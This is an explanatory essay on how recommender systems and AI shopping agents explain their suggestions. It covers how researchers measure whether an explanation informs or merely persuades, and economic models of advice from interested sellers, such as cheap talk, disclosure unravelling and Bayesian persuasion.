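# Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade: transparency in AI recommendations and agents

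## What separates informing from persuading?

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user, such as products in a shop, films on a streaming service or posts in a social feed. Many of these systems add a short reason for what they show, which researchers call an explanation. An explanation can help users judge whether an item suits them, but it can also make them more willing to take the item whether or not it does. Both are old design goals. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) recount that Buchanan and Shortliffe, writing about expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists), named debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion as purposes of explanation.

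The difference now matters to many people. According to the National Retail Federation, 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend of 2026 (NPR, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, 2026).

### From a catalogue to one suggestion

No system can evaluate every item in a large catalogue in detail, so most work in stages. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, part of a course for developers, describes a common design. A fast, rough model first selects candidates. At YouTube, this step cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model then scores the candidates and picks around ten to display. A third step adjusts the order, for example by removing items the user has disliked, favouring newer ones or adding variety. The system then presents the results, along with labels and any explanation,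 in a chosen layout. The first step removes nearly everything in the catalogue before the more precise model scores any items.

The social network X has published the code of its "For You" feed, which makes a real pipeline visible. As X (2026) describes it, the system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It filters out duplicates, old posts, muted keywords and posts the user has already seen. For each post that remains, a model predicts the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

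score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

Likes and shares carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. The system lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts and keeps the top of the list. A separate module places advertisements in the feed.

This score measures predicted engagement. Whether a post is accurate or worth the reader's time affects the score only to the extent that it changes what people click. An explanation like "because you enjoy gardening" would not correspond to any term in the sum, even if the reader does enjoy gardening and the post is about roses.

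The operator's preferences affect the ranking through the choice of what to score. Google warns developers that this choice can dramatically change the ranking. Suppose a shop sells two vacuum cleaners. A customer has a 10% chance of buying model A, which earns the shop $20, and a 6% chance of buying model B, which earns it $50. Ranking by likelihood of purchase puts A first, while ranking by expected profit puts B first, at $3.00 against $2.00. The customer may not be able to tell from the page which rule the shop used.

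Assistants built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that answers in ordinary language, change both what goes into a recommendation and what comes out. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) compares classical systems, which learn from past clicks, ratings and purchases and return a ranked list, with LLM-based ones, which infer preferences from the user's prompts and produce text. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a tool that asks about budget and desired features, searches the web, lets the user mark products "Not interested" or "More like this", and after a few minutes delivers a buyer's guide with top products and trade-offs. At launch, users clicked through to a retailer to buy. On older sites, the explanation was often a recognizable template that software filled in after the ranking. A buyer's guide presents the choice and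 the case for it in the same fluent prose, so readers have little to help them tell the two apart.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions for the user, such as searching, comparing and buying. Using an LLM is not enough to make a system an agent. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) bases the distinction on who controls the sequence of steps. Software that always looks up cakes, then decorations, then party favours for a child's birthday follows an order set by its designers. A more autonomous system can choose to gather more evidence, ask a question, revise its ranking or stop. The paper treats this difference as one of degree. Meta, OpenAI and other companies are now releasing agents that shop for consumers, while some retailers, including Amazon, block such agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

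The user sees less at each of these steps. A ranked list shows a suggestion next to other options, a buyer's guide shows a handful of products, and an agent with permission to pay might leave only a receipt. The less the user can inspect directly, the more they have to rely on the explanation.

### Seven things an explanation can be for

The computer scientists Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims, which later researchers have widely adopted:

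- **Transparency:** to explain how the system works. Amazon's line "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought" does a little of this.
- **Scrutability:** to let users tell the system that it is wrong, for example that it has misread their taste.
- **Trust:** to raise users' confidence in the system.
- **Effectiveness:** to help users make good decisions.
- **Persuasiveness:** to convince users to try or buy.
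- **Efficiency:** to help users decide faster.
- **Satisfaction:** to make the system easier or more enjoyable to use.

Researchers still use the list. *From latent factors to language* (2025) had 326 participants assess LLM-written explanations on five of the seven purposes. Across the studies that *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) covers, transparency is the most common purpose, followed by effectiveness.

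Serving one aim of an explanation can undermine another, and persuasiveness and effectiveness conflict most sharply. When an item doesn't suit the user, an effective explanation makes them less likely to choose it and a persuasive one makes them more likely to, so no explanation of that item can do both for that user.

Other conflicts are milder. A full list of features may improve a decision but slow it down. In Tintarev and Masthoff's own experiments, personalised explanations were less effective, though they may have pleased users more. Transparency can also reduce trust, because, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out, an explanation may be hard to understand or may reveal undesirable behaviour. It seems odd to count the second outcome as a failure, since a good explanation ought to lower a customer's trust in a shop if it truthfully reveals that the shop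 sorts by profit.

Informing and persuading also serve different people. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes persuasiveness as mainly a benefit to providers, such as sellers and content creators, and notes that an explanation can persuade without honestly reflecting the model. That is a fair description of commerce, but persuasion has other uses. The stated goal of *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) is to persuade people to make greener purchases. Many people will approve of that cause, but the explanations are still meant to influence what people choose, which is different from helping them find out what they would be happy with.

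### One vacuum cleaner, two true explanations

Informing and persuading are easiest to separate by their effects. An explanation informs when it brings a user's estimate of how much they will like a product closer to how much they would like it after using it for a while. It persuades when it raises that estimate, and with it the chance that the user accepts the product, whether or not the estimate becomes more accurate. This distinction follows *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2008), which calls an explanation effective if it helps the user correctly estimate their own valuation of an item. In that paper, persuasion concerns only the estimate the user makes before trying the item.

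Now take an invented cordless vacuum cleaner and two explanations, every word of both true:

1. "Our best-selling cordless: 12,000 buyers rate it 4.6 out of 5, and it's 30% off until Sunday."
2. "Quieter than most at this price. The battery lasts 20 minutes, and it struggles on thick carpet."

Two people are shopping for the same machine. One lives in a studio flat with wooden floors and would end up rating it 6 out of 7. The other has a large carpeted house and would end up rating it 2. Before reading anything, both guess 4.

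Suppose the first explanation raises both owners to 6. The studio owner's error falls from 2 points to zero, but the house owner's doubles from 2 to 4. Suppose the second explanation moves the studio owner to 6 and the house owner to 2, which leaves neither with any error. Both explanations would pass a fact-check, but the first has probably sold two vacuum cleaners and the second only one.

The first explanation does contain some information. An average over 12,000 buyers is decent evidence that the machine is not junk, and a discount matters to anyone who wants it. But the explanation gives no fact that would help distinguish the people the machine suits from those it doesn't. Whoever picks the facts can steer the result without saying anything false, by keeping those that raise everyone's estimate and leaving out those that would lower someone's.

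Both explanations persuaded and informed the studio owner, so one happy customer is poor evidence of which kind a shop is using. The difference shows up when a product suits a person badly, and researchers who want to measure it have to include such cases. It also helps if the system can advise against something. Some of Tintarev and Masthoff's film explanations did this, opening with "Unfortunately" and then naming a genre the user had asked to avoid.

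These definitions don't depend on motive. A salesman on commission may inform a customer very well, and economists have worked out conditions under which advice is useful even when the adviser has a stake in the decision. A well-meaning assistant can leave someone with a less accurate estimate than they started with.

### The item, the process and the interests behind it

Both vacuum explanations describe only the item (its noise, battery, price and buyers). An explanation may instead describe the system's process ("I compared eleven models under $250 and sorted them by noise") or the recommender's interests ("this site earns 8% if you buy through the link"). A statement about one of these subjects implies nothing about the other two.

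In *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, Balog and Radlinski (2020) reserve "explanation" for an honest account of the mechanism that produced a suggestion. They distinguish this from a justification, a plausible reason why the user might want the item, which may be unrelated to how the system chose it. Usage varies; Tintarev (2023) says only that people "sometimes" use "justification" for an explanation that is useful but not fully transparent. Faithfulness is the match between the reasons an explanation gives and what produced the recommendation.

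A justification can help a user judge an item even if it doesn't describe how the system chose it. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example of "It is a funny comedy", attached to a film that the system picked by collaborative filtering (finding other users with similar ratings). The sentence may help the viewer decide, though the film's humor played no direct part in the choice. A faithful explanation, meanwhile, isn't necessarily useful. "Our model put the chance that you would reply to this post at 3%" might be an exact report of a social feed's calculation, but nobody could use it to decide whether the post is worth reading.

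*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes that explanations that are not factual can still lead users to accept recommendations. Its experiment therefore included explanations that a model had to write without truthful information about the user's preferences or the recommendation method.

Faithfulness matters even when the description of the item is accurate. Suppose the shop ranked the vacuum cleaner first for its profit margin, and an LLM then wrote the frank second explanation. The customer judges this machine correctly but now believes that the shop looks for quiet machines, and will rely on that belief for the next purchase. They also don't know that a quieter and cheaper model was ranked fourth, so they can choose poorly among the machines even though they judge this one correctly.

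Interests need separate treatment because a complete account of how a system works can still omit who gains from it. A site might rank products strictly by noise and collect its 8% commission on whatever the customer buys. The commission wouldn't affect the ranking, but it would give the site a reason to recommend buying something over buying nothing. None of the seven aims covers this, as transparency concerns only how the system works.

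A user who wants to judge a recommendation, and not just the recommended item, needs three disclosures. The first is the criteria the system used to select and rank options, with some idea of how much each one counted. The second is the rejected alternatives, which are options the system could have recommended but filtered out, ranked lower or did not show. The third is any conflict of interest, which is a gain to the recommender or its operator that depends on which option the user takes. With the criteria, the user can check whether the system was looking for what they wanted. With the alternatives, the user can see what a different weighting would have produced. A conflict of interest is a reason to check the other two disclosures more carefully. A seller can still use these disclosures to persuade, for example by picking a weak alternative to make the favourite look good or by citing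 criteria that had little to do with the result.

OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* touches on all three. The criteria it lists are the user's query, memory of earlier conversations, product data such as price and description, safety policies, and responses the model generates before it considers any new search results. Users have no obvious way to examine those responses. The page also says that the weighting depends on the request, so price counts for more when the user sets a $30 budget. The model also generates labels such as "Budget-friendly", which might mean only that reviewers often mention good value.

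The page acknowledges that ChatGPT may not show every available product. For example, it may leave out clown costumes for a dog whose owner dislikes clowns. Options can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the user's preferences, since a shopping agent cannot buy from a retailer that blocks it, however good its offer. On conflicts of interest, OpenAI states that product results are not ads and that its partnerships do not influence them.

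These statements describe the system in general. A shopper looking at a particular vacuum cleaner would not learn from them which criterion put it at the top or which model came second. The shopper can ask ChatGPT to compare products, explain the trade-offs or suggest alternatives, but cannot tell from the answer whether it describes how the selection happened or is a justification composed on request.

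## How can researchers tell which one an explanation does?

One of the earliest studies of explanations measured only whether they persuaded. In *Explaining collaborative filtering recommendations* (2000), the computer scientists Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl compared 21 styles of explanation for a film recommender. They asked users how likely they would be to see the film and ranked the styles by their answers. The top-ranked style was a bar chart of the ratings that similar users had given the film.

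The study did not measure whether people enjoyed the films. A rating taken beforehand would be the same whether the winning chart led people to films they liked or films they disliked. If a shop ran this test on the two vacuum cleaner explanations, "12,000 buyers rate it 4.6 out of 5" would probably score higher than "it struggles on thick carpet".

### Rating the same item twice

Bilgic and Mooney proposed a remedy in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005), a study of book recommendations. It has three steps:

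1. The user sees an explanation and rates the book from that alone.
2. The user finds out much more about the book. Reading a whole book takes too long for an experiment, so Bilgic and Mooney had people look at online reviews.
3. The user rates the book again.

Call the first rating *e* and the second *a*. For each recommendation, the difference is

d = e − a

A positive difference means that the explanation oversold the book, and a negative one that it undersold it. Over *n* recommendations, the researchers look at three figures:

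mean difference = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

spread = the standard deviation of d₁ … dₙ

correlation = how closely *e* and *a* rise and fall together, from −1 to 1

A good explanation, in the sense of an effective one, has a mean difference near 0, a small spread and a high correlation.

Bilgic and Mooney collected ratings from 34 people on 53 recommendations. With charts of similar users' ratings, the kind that had done best in 2000, people rated books an average of 0.74 points higher after seeing the chart than they did later. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.02, so the first did not predict the second. Explanations that listed keywords from the book's description did better, with a mean difference of 0.00 and a correlation of 0.34. Gedikli et al. concluded that charts of this kind promote items well but make their quality harder to judge, which can leave users dissatisfied with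 the system in the long run.

A correlation of 0.34 is still modest, since it means the first ratings accounted for only about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in the second ones. With only 53 recommendations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.34 runs from about 0.08 to 0.56, and the interval around −0.02 extends up to about 0.25. The study gives stronger evidence that charts lead people to overrate recommendations than that keywords help people judge them accurately.

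The mean difference can also mislead by itself, because positive and negative differences cancel out. The two vacuum cleaner owners both guessed 4 before reading anything and would end up at 6 and 2, so the differences are −2 and +2 and the mean is 0. Giving them no explanation at all would therefore get a perfect score on this measure.

This happens with real data too. In one experiment by Tintarev and Masthoff, people rated short films on a seven-point scale before and after watching them. For one type of explanation the mean difference was only −0.08, yet the typical person was wrong by 1.78 points. Some people guessed far too high, others guessed far too low, and the errors cancelled. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore ignore the sign of each difference when they average:

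mean absolute difference = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) / n

They also keep the signed mean because it shows the direction of the error. In earlier work, they found that users mind overestimates more than underestimates, particularly for expensive products.

A high correlation isn't enough either. If an explanation makes everyone's estimate two points higher than their later rating, the correlation is still 1, but everyone who buys is disappointed.

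### What counts as trying the product

The second rating is meant to show how much the user really likes the item, but online reviews are a doubtful source for that. Tintarev and Masthoff counted 326 good ratings, 19 middling ones and 25 bad ones for the 22 cameras they took from Amazon. If an explanation and the reviews both oversell a camera, the two ratings agree and the explanation looks accurate.

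Tintarev and Masthoff ran four experiments, with 33 to 48 participants each, to test whether personalised explanations help people judge items. In three of them, the second step used reviews. In the camera experiment, the personalised explanation gave the three features the participant had called most important, while the standard one always gave price, brand and type. Participants who read the personalised version misjudged the cameras by 1.88 points on average, against 1.14 for the standard version. They nonetheless rated the personalised explanations higher, 3.27 out of 7 against 2.38.

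The two film experiments that used reviews showed the same pattern in accuracy, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the fourth experiment, participants watched the films, which lasted 3 to 30 minutes. Personalised and standard explanations had similar errors, at 1.69 and 1.78. Stating only whether the film was among the top 50 short films on the Internet Movie Database gave a lower error of 1.09.

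That last result probably reflects the measure more than the explanation. Participants who got the bare statement declined to give a first rating 29% of the time, compared with 7% and 11% for the other two types, and the calculation leaves those cases out. Many of those who did answer chose the middle of the scale. A guess of 4 out of 7 can be off by at most 3 points, while a guess of 7 can be off by 6, so an explanation can score well because it tells people too little to move them from the middle. For this reason Tintarev and Masthoff advise researchers to publish the distribution of ratings with any effectiveness figure, and they analyse refusals separately.

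They conclude that personalisation clearly made explanations less effective in most cases. That seems a little strong, since only the camera experiment shows a significant loss compared with standard explanations. It is safer to say that personalisation made explanations more pleasing but not more useful. This may be because it produces firmer opinions. A viewer who reads that a favourite actor is in the film may expect to love it, then find that the actor has a tiny part.

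In *Do Social Explanations Work?*, Sharma and Cosley (2013) also had people try the items, but after a delay. They showed 237 Facebook users unfamiliar musical artists that their friends had Liked. Each artist came with a picture and one of five social explanations, such as the number of friends who Liked the artist or the name of a close friend. Users rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check the artist out. At least three days later, 175 of them returned, listened to three songs by each of several of these artists and rated how much they liked them. They did not see the explanations again.

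Explanations that named a close friend and gave the number of other friends were the most persuasive, with an average rating of 2.71 for wanting to try the music. Explanations that named a randomly chosen friend averaged 2.08. After people listened to the music, their average liking ratings for the five types of explanation ranged from 4.14 to 4.86, and the differences were not significant. Across all artists, the correlation between wanting to try the music and liking it was 0.17.

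That correlation casts doubt on any measure that treats interest as a sign of later satisfaction, but it is easy to overinterpret. People can be curious about a band without expecting to enjoy it, so the two ratings measure different things. Every artist also came with some kind of explanation, so the correlation for a name and a picture alone is unknown.

Sharma and Cosley also tried to estimate how much of each first rating came from the explanation. They modelled a rating *x* as a mixture of two distributions:

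h(x) = a × αe^(−αx) + (1 − a) × N(x; μ, σ)

The first term falls away steeply from 0 and represents what users would expect of an unknown artist anyway. The second is a bell curve with centre μ and width σ, and represents the effect of the explanation. The weight *a* was 0.74 when the explanation gave only a count of friends and 0.61 when it also named a close one. By this estimate, explanations matter less than users' own expectations. But this split assumes that any cluster of high ratings is due to the explanation, and a user who liked the look of some of the bands would produce the same cluster.

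### Measuring choices

People can rate an item without committing to it, but shoppers have to pick something, so Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) measured choices in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*. Their 129 participants first went through a pool of 400 films and marked which ones they had seen and liked. The researchers used three recommendation algorithms to rank the films each person had not seen. They then offered each person three films at a time, one from each third of that person's ranking, and asked which one they would take as a free rental on a journey.

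In most rounds, each film came with four short points taken from viewers' reviews, such as "suspenseful" or "predictable". A balanced explanation had two good points and two bad ones. In the test rounds, the researchers slanted the explanation of one randomly chosen film by giving it three or four good points, or three or four bad ones. The other two films had balanced explanations. As with the first vacuum cleaner explanation, the slant comes entirely from which points the reader sees.

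The table gives the percentage of choices that went to each film. The margins of error are between 6 and 9 percentage points.

| What participants saw | Top film | Middle film | Bottom film |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 43 | 31 | 26 |
| Balanced explanations | 40 | 28 | 32 |
| Top film, mostly good points | 49 | 25 | 26 |
| Top film, mostly bad points | 37 | 34 | 29 |
| Middle film, mostly good points | 37 | 42 | 21 |
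| Middle film, mostly bad points | 41 | 30 | 28 |
| Bottom film, mostly good points | 36 | 27 | 38 |
| Bottom film, mostly bad points | 50 | 29 | 21 |

People chose the bottom film 38% of the time when its explanation gave mostly good points, about as often as they chose the top film when its explanation gave mostly bad points. Balog and colleagues describe the 38% as an increase of almost 19% over the balanced explanations. In percentage points the increase is six, from 32 to 38, and the confidence intervals (32 ± 7 and 38 ± 9) mostly overlap. Every slanted figure in the table has an interval that overlaps with the balanced one. This doesn't prove that slanting had no effect, but the individual figures are only weak evidence of one.

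Comparing the two slants directly gives a clearer result. Participants chose the bottom film 38% of the time with mostly good points and 21% with mostly bad ones, and the intervals for those figures don't overlap. The difference was larger when participants saw the points as a list with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons (40% against 19%) than when an LLM rewrote them as sentences (35% against 23%).

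Some results are odd. Balanced explanations were meant to be neutral, but the bottom film overtook the middle one when they were used. The researchers suggest that a mix of praise and criticism might encourage riskier picks, or that the ranking might not separate middle films from bottom ones very well. The middle film also gained slightly when its explanation listed mostly bad points.

The experiment shows that the selection of points in an explanation affects what people choose. It is harder to tell whether it makes their choices worse, because nobody watched the films. The "top" film was an algorithm's prediction, and without explanations participants agreed with it only 43% of the time, compared with 33% for picking at random. A participant who switched to the bottom film after reading about its "magnificent acting" may have been misled by a slanted summary or may have learned something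 the algorithm didn't know.

### What questionnaires pick up

Asking people what they think of an explanation is much easier. *From latent factors to language*, for example, measured effectiveness by asking participants whether they agreed with statements such as "The explanation helps me determine whether I would like the recommended movie." It also asked whether they felt able to make an informed decision.

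An explanation can make people feel informed without informing them. The camera buyers in Tintarev and Masthoff's experiment preferred the explanations that led to larger errors. Tintarev and Masthoff warn that perceived effectiveness may overlap with satisfaction, which is partly why they use the two ratings.

Users who are asked about transparency also can't see what the explanation is supposed to reveal. The recommender in *From latent factors to language* predicted ratings from a weighted mix of five invented "user types". One group of participants read explanations that an LLM had written from those types and weights. Another read explanations written from films they had previously liked, which the system did not directly use to choose recommendations. The second group rated its explanations as slightly more transparent about why the system had recommended the film and how the system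 worked, even though those explanations were less faithful. Participants may have found references to familiar films more concrete than vague remarks about epic and emotional stories.

Trust is also a poor outcome measure, because a high score is good only if the system deserves the trust, and the score doesn't measure that. Satisfaction with an explanation has the same weakness, since people can find flattery very satisfying. Both are useful to a company that wants to know whether customers will come back, but neither shows whether those customers chose well.

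People may also misjudge how much an explanation sways them. In the same film study, participants tended to agree that the explanation made them more likely to watch, but they rated the recommended films no higher than did a fourth group that had seen only a synopsis. The two results could both be right, since liking the sound of a film isn't quite the same as being willing to watch it, and ratings were high in all groups. Without the fourth group, the study would have had only participants' own reports of the explanation's effect.

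Some older studies combined methods. Gedikli's group later compared ten explanation types and found that tag clouds, which display descriptive words in different sizes, did particularly well on perceived transparency and satisfaction but took users more mental effort. Balog and colleagues note that this comparison also used Bilgic and Mooney's two ratings, so it could check whether users' estimates were accurate as well as whether they liked the explanations.

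Much of the 2025 research relies on questionnaires. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) randomly assigned 759 people to film recommendations with no explanation, a generic one or one based on their viewing history. Participants rated the explanation's persuasiveness, effectiveness, efficiency and helpfulness, as well as their own satisfaction and intention to watch, and 30 of them were interviewed. *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025) asked 129 people about trust, transparency, effectiveness and satisfaction, and purely positive explanations scored higher on all four than those that included drawbacks. A questionnaire can't show whether the positive explanations helped anyone choose a film or were just nicer to read.

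Some researchers evaluate explanations without people. For machine-written explanations, they often compute how closely the wording matches a reference text, which doesn't measure whether a reader would choose better. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) considers a newer option, using LLMs as evaluators. An LLM can judge whether an explanation reads well or sounds helpful, but it can't use the recommended product for six months and report whether it was a good choice.

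### Clicks, accuracy and regret

Companies with a live service can compare how often users click or buy with and without an explanation. These figures record real behaviour on a large scale, but they measure acceptance, which persuasion raises. Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, point out that a click doesn't necessarily mean that the user is satisfied. A shop would learn more from returns and later ratings, but these cover only the products that people bought, so they miss customers whom an explanation wrongly put off.

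Signal detection theory offers a way to separate acceptance from good judgment. It describes how well someone tells a signal from noise, and it keeps that ability apart from the person's general readiness to say yes. For a shopper, let the signal be a product that suits them. The hit rate *H* is the share of suitable products that the shopper accepts, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of unsuitable ones that they accept. When *H* is at least as large as *F*, sensitivity is

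A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

A value of 0.5 means that the shopper can't tell suitable products from unsuitable ones, and 1 means that they always can. Bias is

B″ = ((1 − H)(1 − F) − HF) / ((1 − H)(1 − F) + HF)

Here 0 is neutral, and values towards −1 mean that the shopper accepts nearly everything.

Suppose that, without an explanation, shoppers accept half of the suitable vacuum cleaners and half of the unsuitable ones. Sensitivity is 0.5 and bias is 0. A sales pitch raises both rates to 90%. Sensitivity stays at 0.5, while bias falls to −0.98. A frank description raises acceptance of suitable machines to 80% and lowers acceptance of unsuitable ones to 20%. Sensitivity rises to 0.88 and bias stays at 0. If half the machines suit the shopper, shoppers buy 90% of the time with the pitch and 50% of the time with the description, so a shop that counted only sales would choose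 the pitch.

These figures are invented. To use the method, researchers have to know which products suit which people, which is hard to find out, and include enough unsuitable products to measure false alarms. Later experiments on over-reliance (following advice when it is wrong) depend on the same idea.

Son and Bolton themselves use the formulas to score the content of explanations. They take claims of the form "this film has a feature that you like" and check both halves. "Fidelity" is whether the film has the feature, which is different from faithfulness to the system's real reasons. "Attunement" is whether the user likes the feature. In a test on a public set of film ratings, the stricter version of their combined score was 0.53 for randomly chosen features and 0.97 for those picked by an advanced explanation method. Each figure comes from only 30 pairs of films and features, and the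 researchers inferred people's likes from their past ratings. Researchers can use the score to detect false claims, but not to tell whether true ones help, because nobody made a decision with the explanations.

None of these measures takes account of options that the user never saw, such as the better vacuum cleaner that the shop ranked fourth. Regret, in the sense that decision theorists use, captures what the user loses by missing it:

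regret = value of the best available option − value of the chosen option

Chen and Pu (2007) used a simpler related measure. Their participants picked a product with the help of a recommender, then looked through the whole catalogue and could change their minds. The fewer people switched, the better the system had served them. Tintarev and Masthoff object that counting switches ignores how much better the new choice is. A switch from a machine the shopper values at 5 to one they value at 6 counts the same as a switch from a 2 to a 6, although the regret is 1 point in the first case and 4 in the second. To calculate regret directly, researchers would need to know how much each person would like every machine in the shop.

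## Can an explanation persuade and still inform?

Economists have studied for decades how much a buyer can learn from a seller who gains from the purchase. In their standard models, the buyer knows what the seller wants and reasons correctly about it, so flattery and tiredness don't affect the buyer's decision. The best-known models differ in whether the buyer can verify what the seller says and whether the seller can commit in advance to a rule for giving advice (Frechette, 2017).

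### When talk is free

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what economists call cheap talk, which is advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving and the listener cannot check.

Suppose a shopper doesn't know how much to spend on a vacuum cleaner. The right amount for their home is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The sales assistant knows the right amount but works on commission, and wants the shopper to spend $100 more. If the shopper believed any exact figure the assistant gave, the assistant would add $100 to the right amount. The shopper would expect this and subtract $100, the assistant would add more, and soon the shopper would learn nothing from exact figures.

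The assistant can still be truthful if it uses only broad categories. Suppose it says "basic" when the right amount is below $300 and "high-end" otherwise. A shopper who hears "basic" spends $150, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high-end" spends $650. If the right amount is exactly $300, the assistant wants the shopper to spend $400. Both $150 and $650 miss that by $250, so neither word serves the assistant better. For any smaller amount, "basic" brings spending closer to what the assistant wants, and for any larger amount, "high-end" does. The assistant therefore has no reason to lie, and the shopper learns a little.

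In this example, each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. If *b* is the bias as a share of the whole scale (here 0.1), *N* ranges are possible only when

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

An assistant who wants an extra $30 can use four categories. One who wants an extra $100 can use two, and one who wants an extra $300 can't say anything that the shopper should believe. Crawford and Sobel proved that advice takes the form of ranges in much more general settings, and that, under some further assumptions, the listener does better when the two sides' interests are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects incorrect statements in one of the proofs, but the theorem still holds.

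The assistant's advice is useful because, unlike many sellers, the assistant isn't trying to get every shopper to spend as much as possible. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that cheap talk conveys nothing when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. A shop that earns $20 on each sale of a certain machine has a reason to call it right for everyone, so the claim is no evidence that the machine is right for any particular shopper.

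Comparisons can be more believable than separate claims about each product. A shop that earns the same on two machines has no reason to lie about which is quieter, even if it would exaggerate how quiet both are. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that gives conditions under which a ranking is credible even though separate claims would not be. A second adviser can also help if both advisers' biases are small. People may also be more honest than the model assumes, since experiments suggest that many dislike lying, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. This reluctance probably doesn't carry over to a sales line that software fills in.

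### When silence counts against the seller

Laws against false advertising, or tests that buyers can repeat, may prevent a seller from describing a product falsely but still allow the seller to withhold information about it. Grossman and Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that such a seller can end up revealing everything.

Suppose a cordless vacuum cleaner's battery might last 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 minutes, all equally likely. The seller knows which, and can either prove it or say nothing. If buyers assume that an unstated battery life is average, 40 minutes, then sellers of the 50- and 60-minute machines will publish theirs. The unstated battery lives are now 20, 30 and 40 minutes, which average 30, so the seller of the 40-minute machine publishes too. That lowers the average to 25, so the seller of the 30-minute machine also publishes. Only the 20-minute seller still says nothing, and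 buyers correctly take silence to mean 20 minutes. Economists call this process unravelling.

This depends on buyers knowing that the seller could have proved the battery life and agreeing that longer is better. Sobel notes that disclosure may be incomplete without this shared ranking. If some customers want a quiet machine and others want a powerful, noisy one, there is no single worst way to read a seller's silence about the motor. Buyers also have to notice the silence, and someone who has never thought about carpets won't wonder why the product page doesn't mention them.

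In laboratory experiments, people tend to be too trusting when others withhold information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a simple game in which senders chose whether to disclose information to receivers. Senders disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and those who expected more trust took advantage of it.

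Shoppers get little feedback that would teach them to notice what sellers leave out. A person might buy a vacuum cleaner once in eight years, and they won't learn what the shop omitted about the machines they didn't buy. An article on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A comparison table that prints "battery life: not stated" would be a simple way to start.

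### Good advice that is worth nothing

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the persuader instead fixes a rule in advance for how the message will depend on the facts, and the listener knows the rule. The paper's example is a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and must report the result honestly to a judge. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, but the investigation that works best for the prosecutor leads her to convict 60% of them.

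The same arithmetic applies to a shop. Suppose a product suits 30% of the people who look at it, and none of them can tell whether it suits them. Buying is worth +1 to someone the product suits and −1 to anyone else, and not buying is worth 0. Without advice, buying is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so nobody buys.

The seller can find out whom the product suits. It recommends the product to all of them, and also to a fraction *q* of the people it doesn't suit. For a buyer who knows this rule, the chance that a recommended product suits them is

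0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

Following the recommendation is worthwhile as long as this chance is at least one half, which means that *q* can be as high as 3/7. At that point, the seller recommends the product correctly to 30% of people and wrongly to another 30% (0.7 × 3/7). If buyers follow advice when they are indifferent, 60% of people buy, and their average gain is

0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0

If the seller recommended the product only to people it suits, 30% would buy and the average gain would be 0.3.

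So an explanation can persuade and inform buyers yet leave them no better off on average. In this example, it raises the purchase rate from zero to 60%. It also makes buyers' beliefs more accurate. Those who get a recommendation correctly raise their estimate that the product is right for them from 30% to 50%, and those who don't get one know that it is wrong for them. But the seller also recommends the product to just enough people it doesn't suit to cancel the benefit buyers would get from the information.

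The sensitivity measure from signal detection theory would not show this, because it doesn't account for how common unsuitable products are or how much buyers lose from a mistake. Buyers accept all the suitable products and 43% of the unsuitable ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.89, slightly above the 0.88 for the frank vacuum cleaner description in the earlier example. Yet with the frank description, buyers here would gain 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.10 on average.

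Frankness can even help persuade. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells certain kinds of buyer that a car isn't for them. This makes him more credible to the other buyers, ideally for him just credible enough that they will buy the car. Admitting that a product "struggles on thick carpet" might serve the same purpose.

Unlike in cheap talk, bringing the seller's and buyers' interests closer doesn't necessarily improve this sort of advice. Suppose the shop offers partial refunds, so a buyer loses 0.5 on a bad purchase instead of 1. Buyers will now follow a recommendation that is right only a third of the time. The seller can raise *q* to 6/7 and sell to 90% of people, and the buyers' average gain is still 0.

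The result depends on the seller keeping to its rule. When the product doesn't suit a customer, the seller would still rather recommend it, and buyers who expect this will ignore the recommendation. The table shows the outcome for the same product under each set of assumptions.

| What the seller can do | Share of people who buy | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Say anything, without committing to a rule | 0% | 0 |
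| Prove that the product suits the buyer, or stay silent | 30% | 0.3 |
| Commit to the rule that sells most | 60% | 0 |

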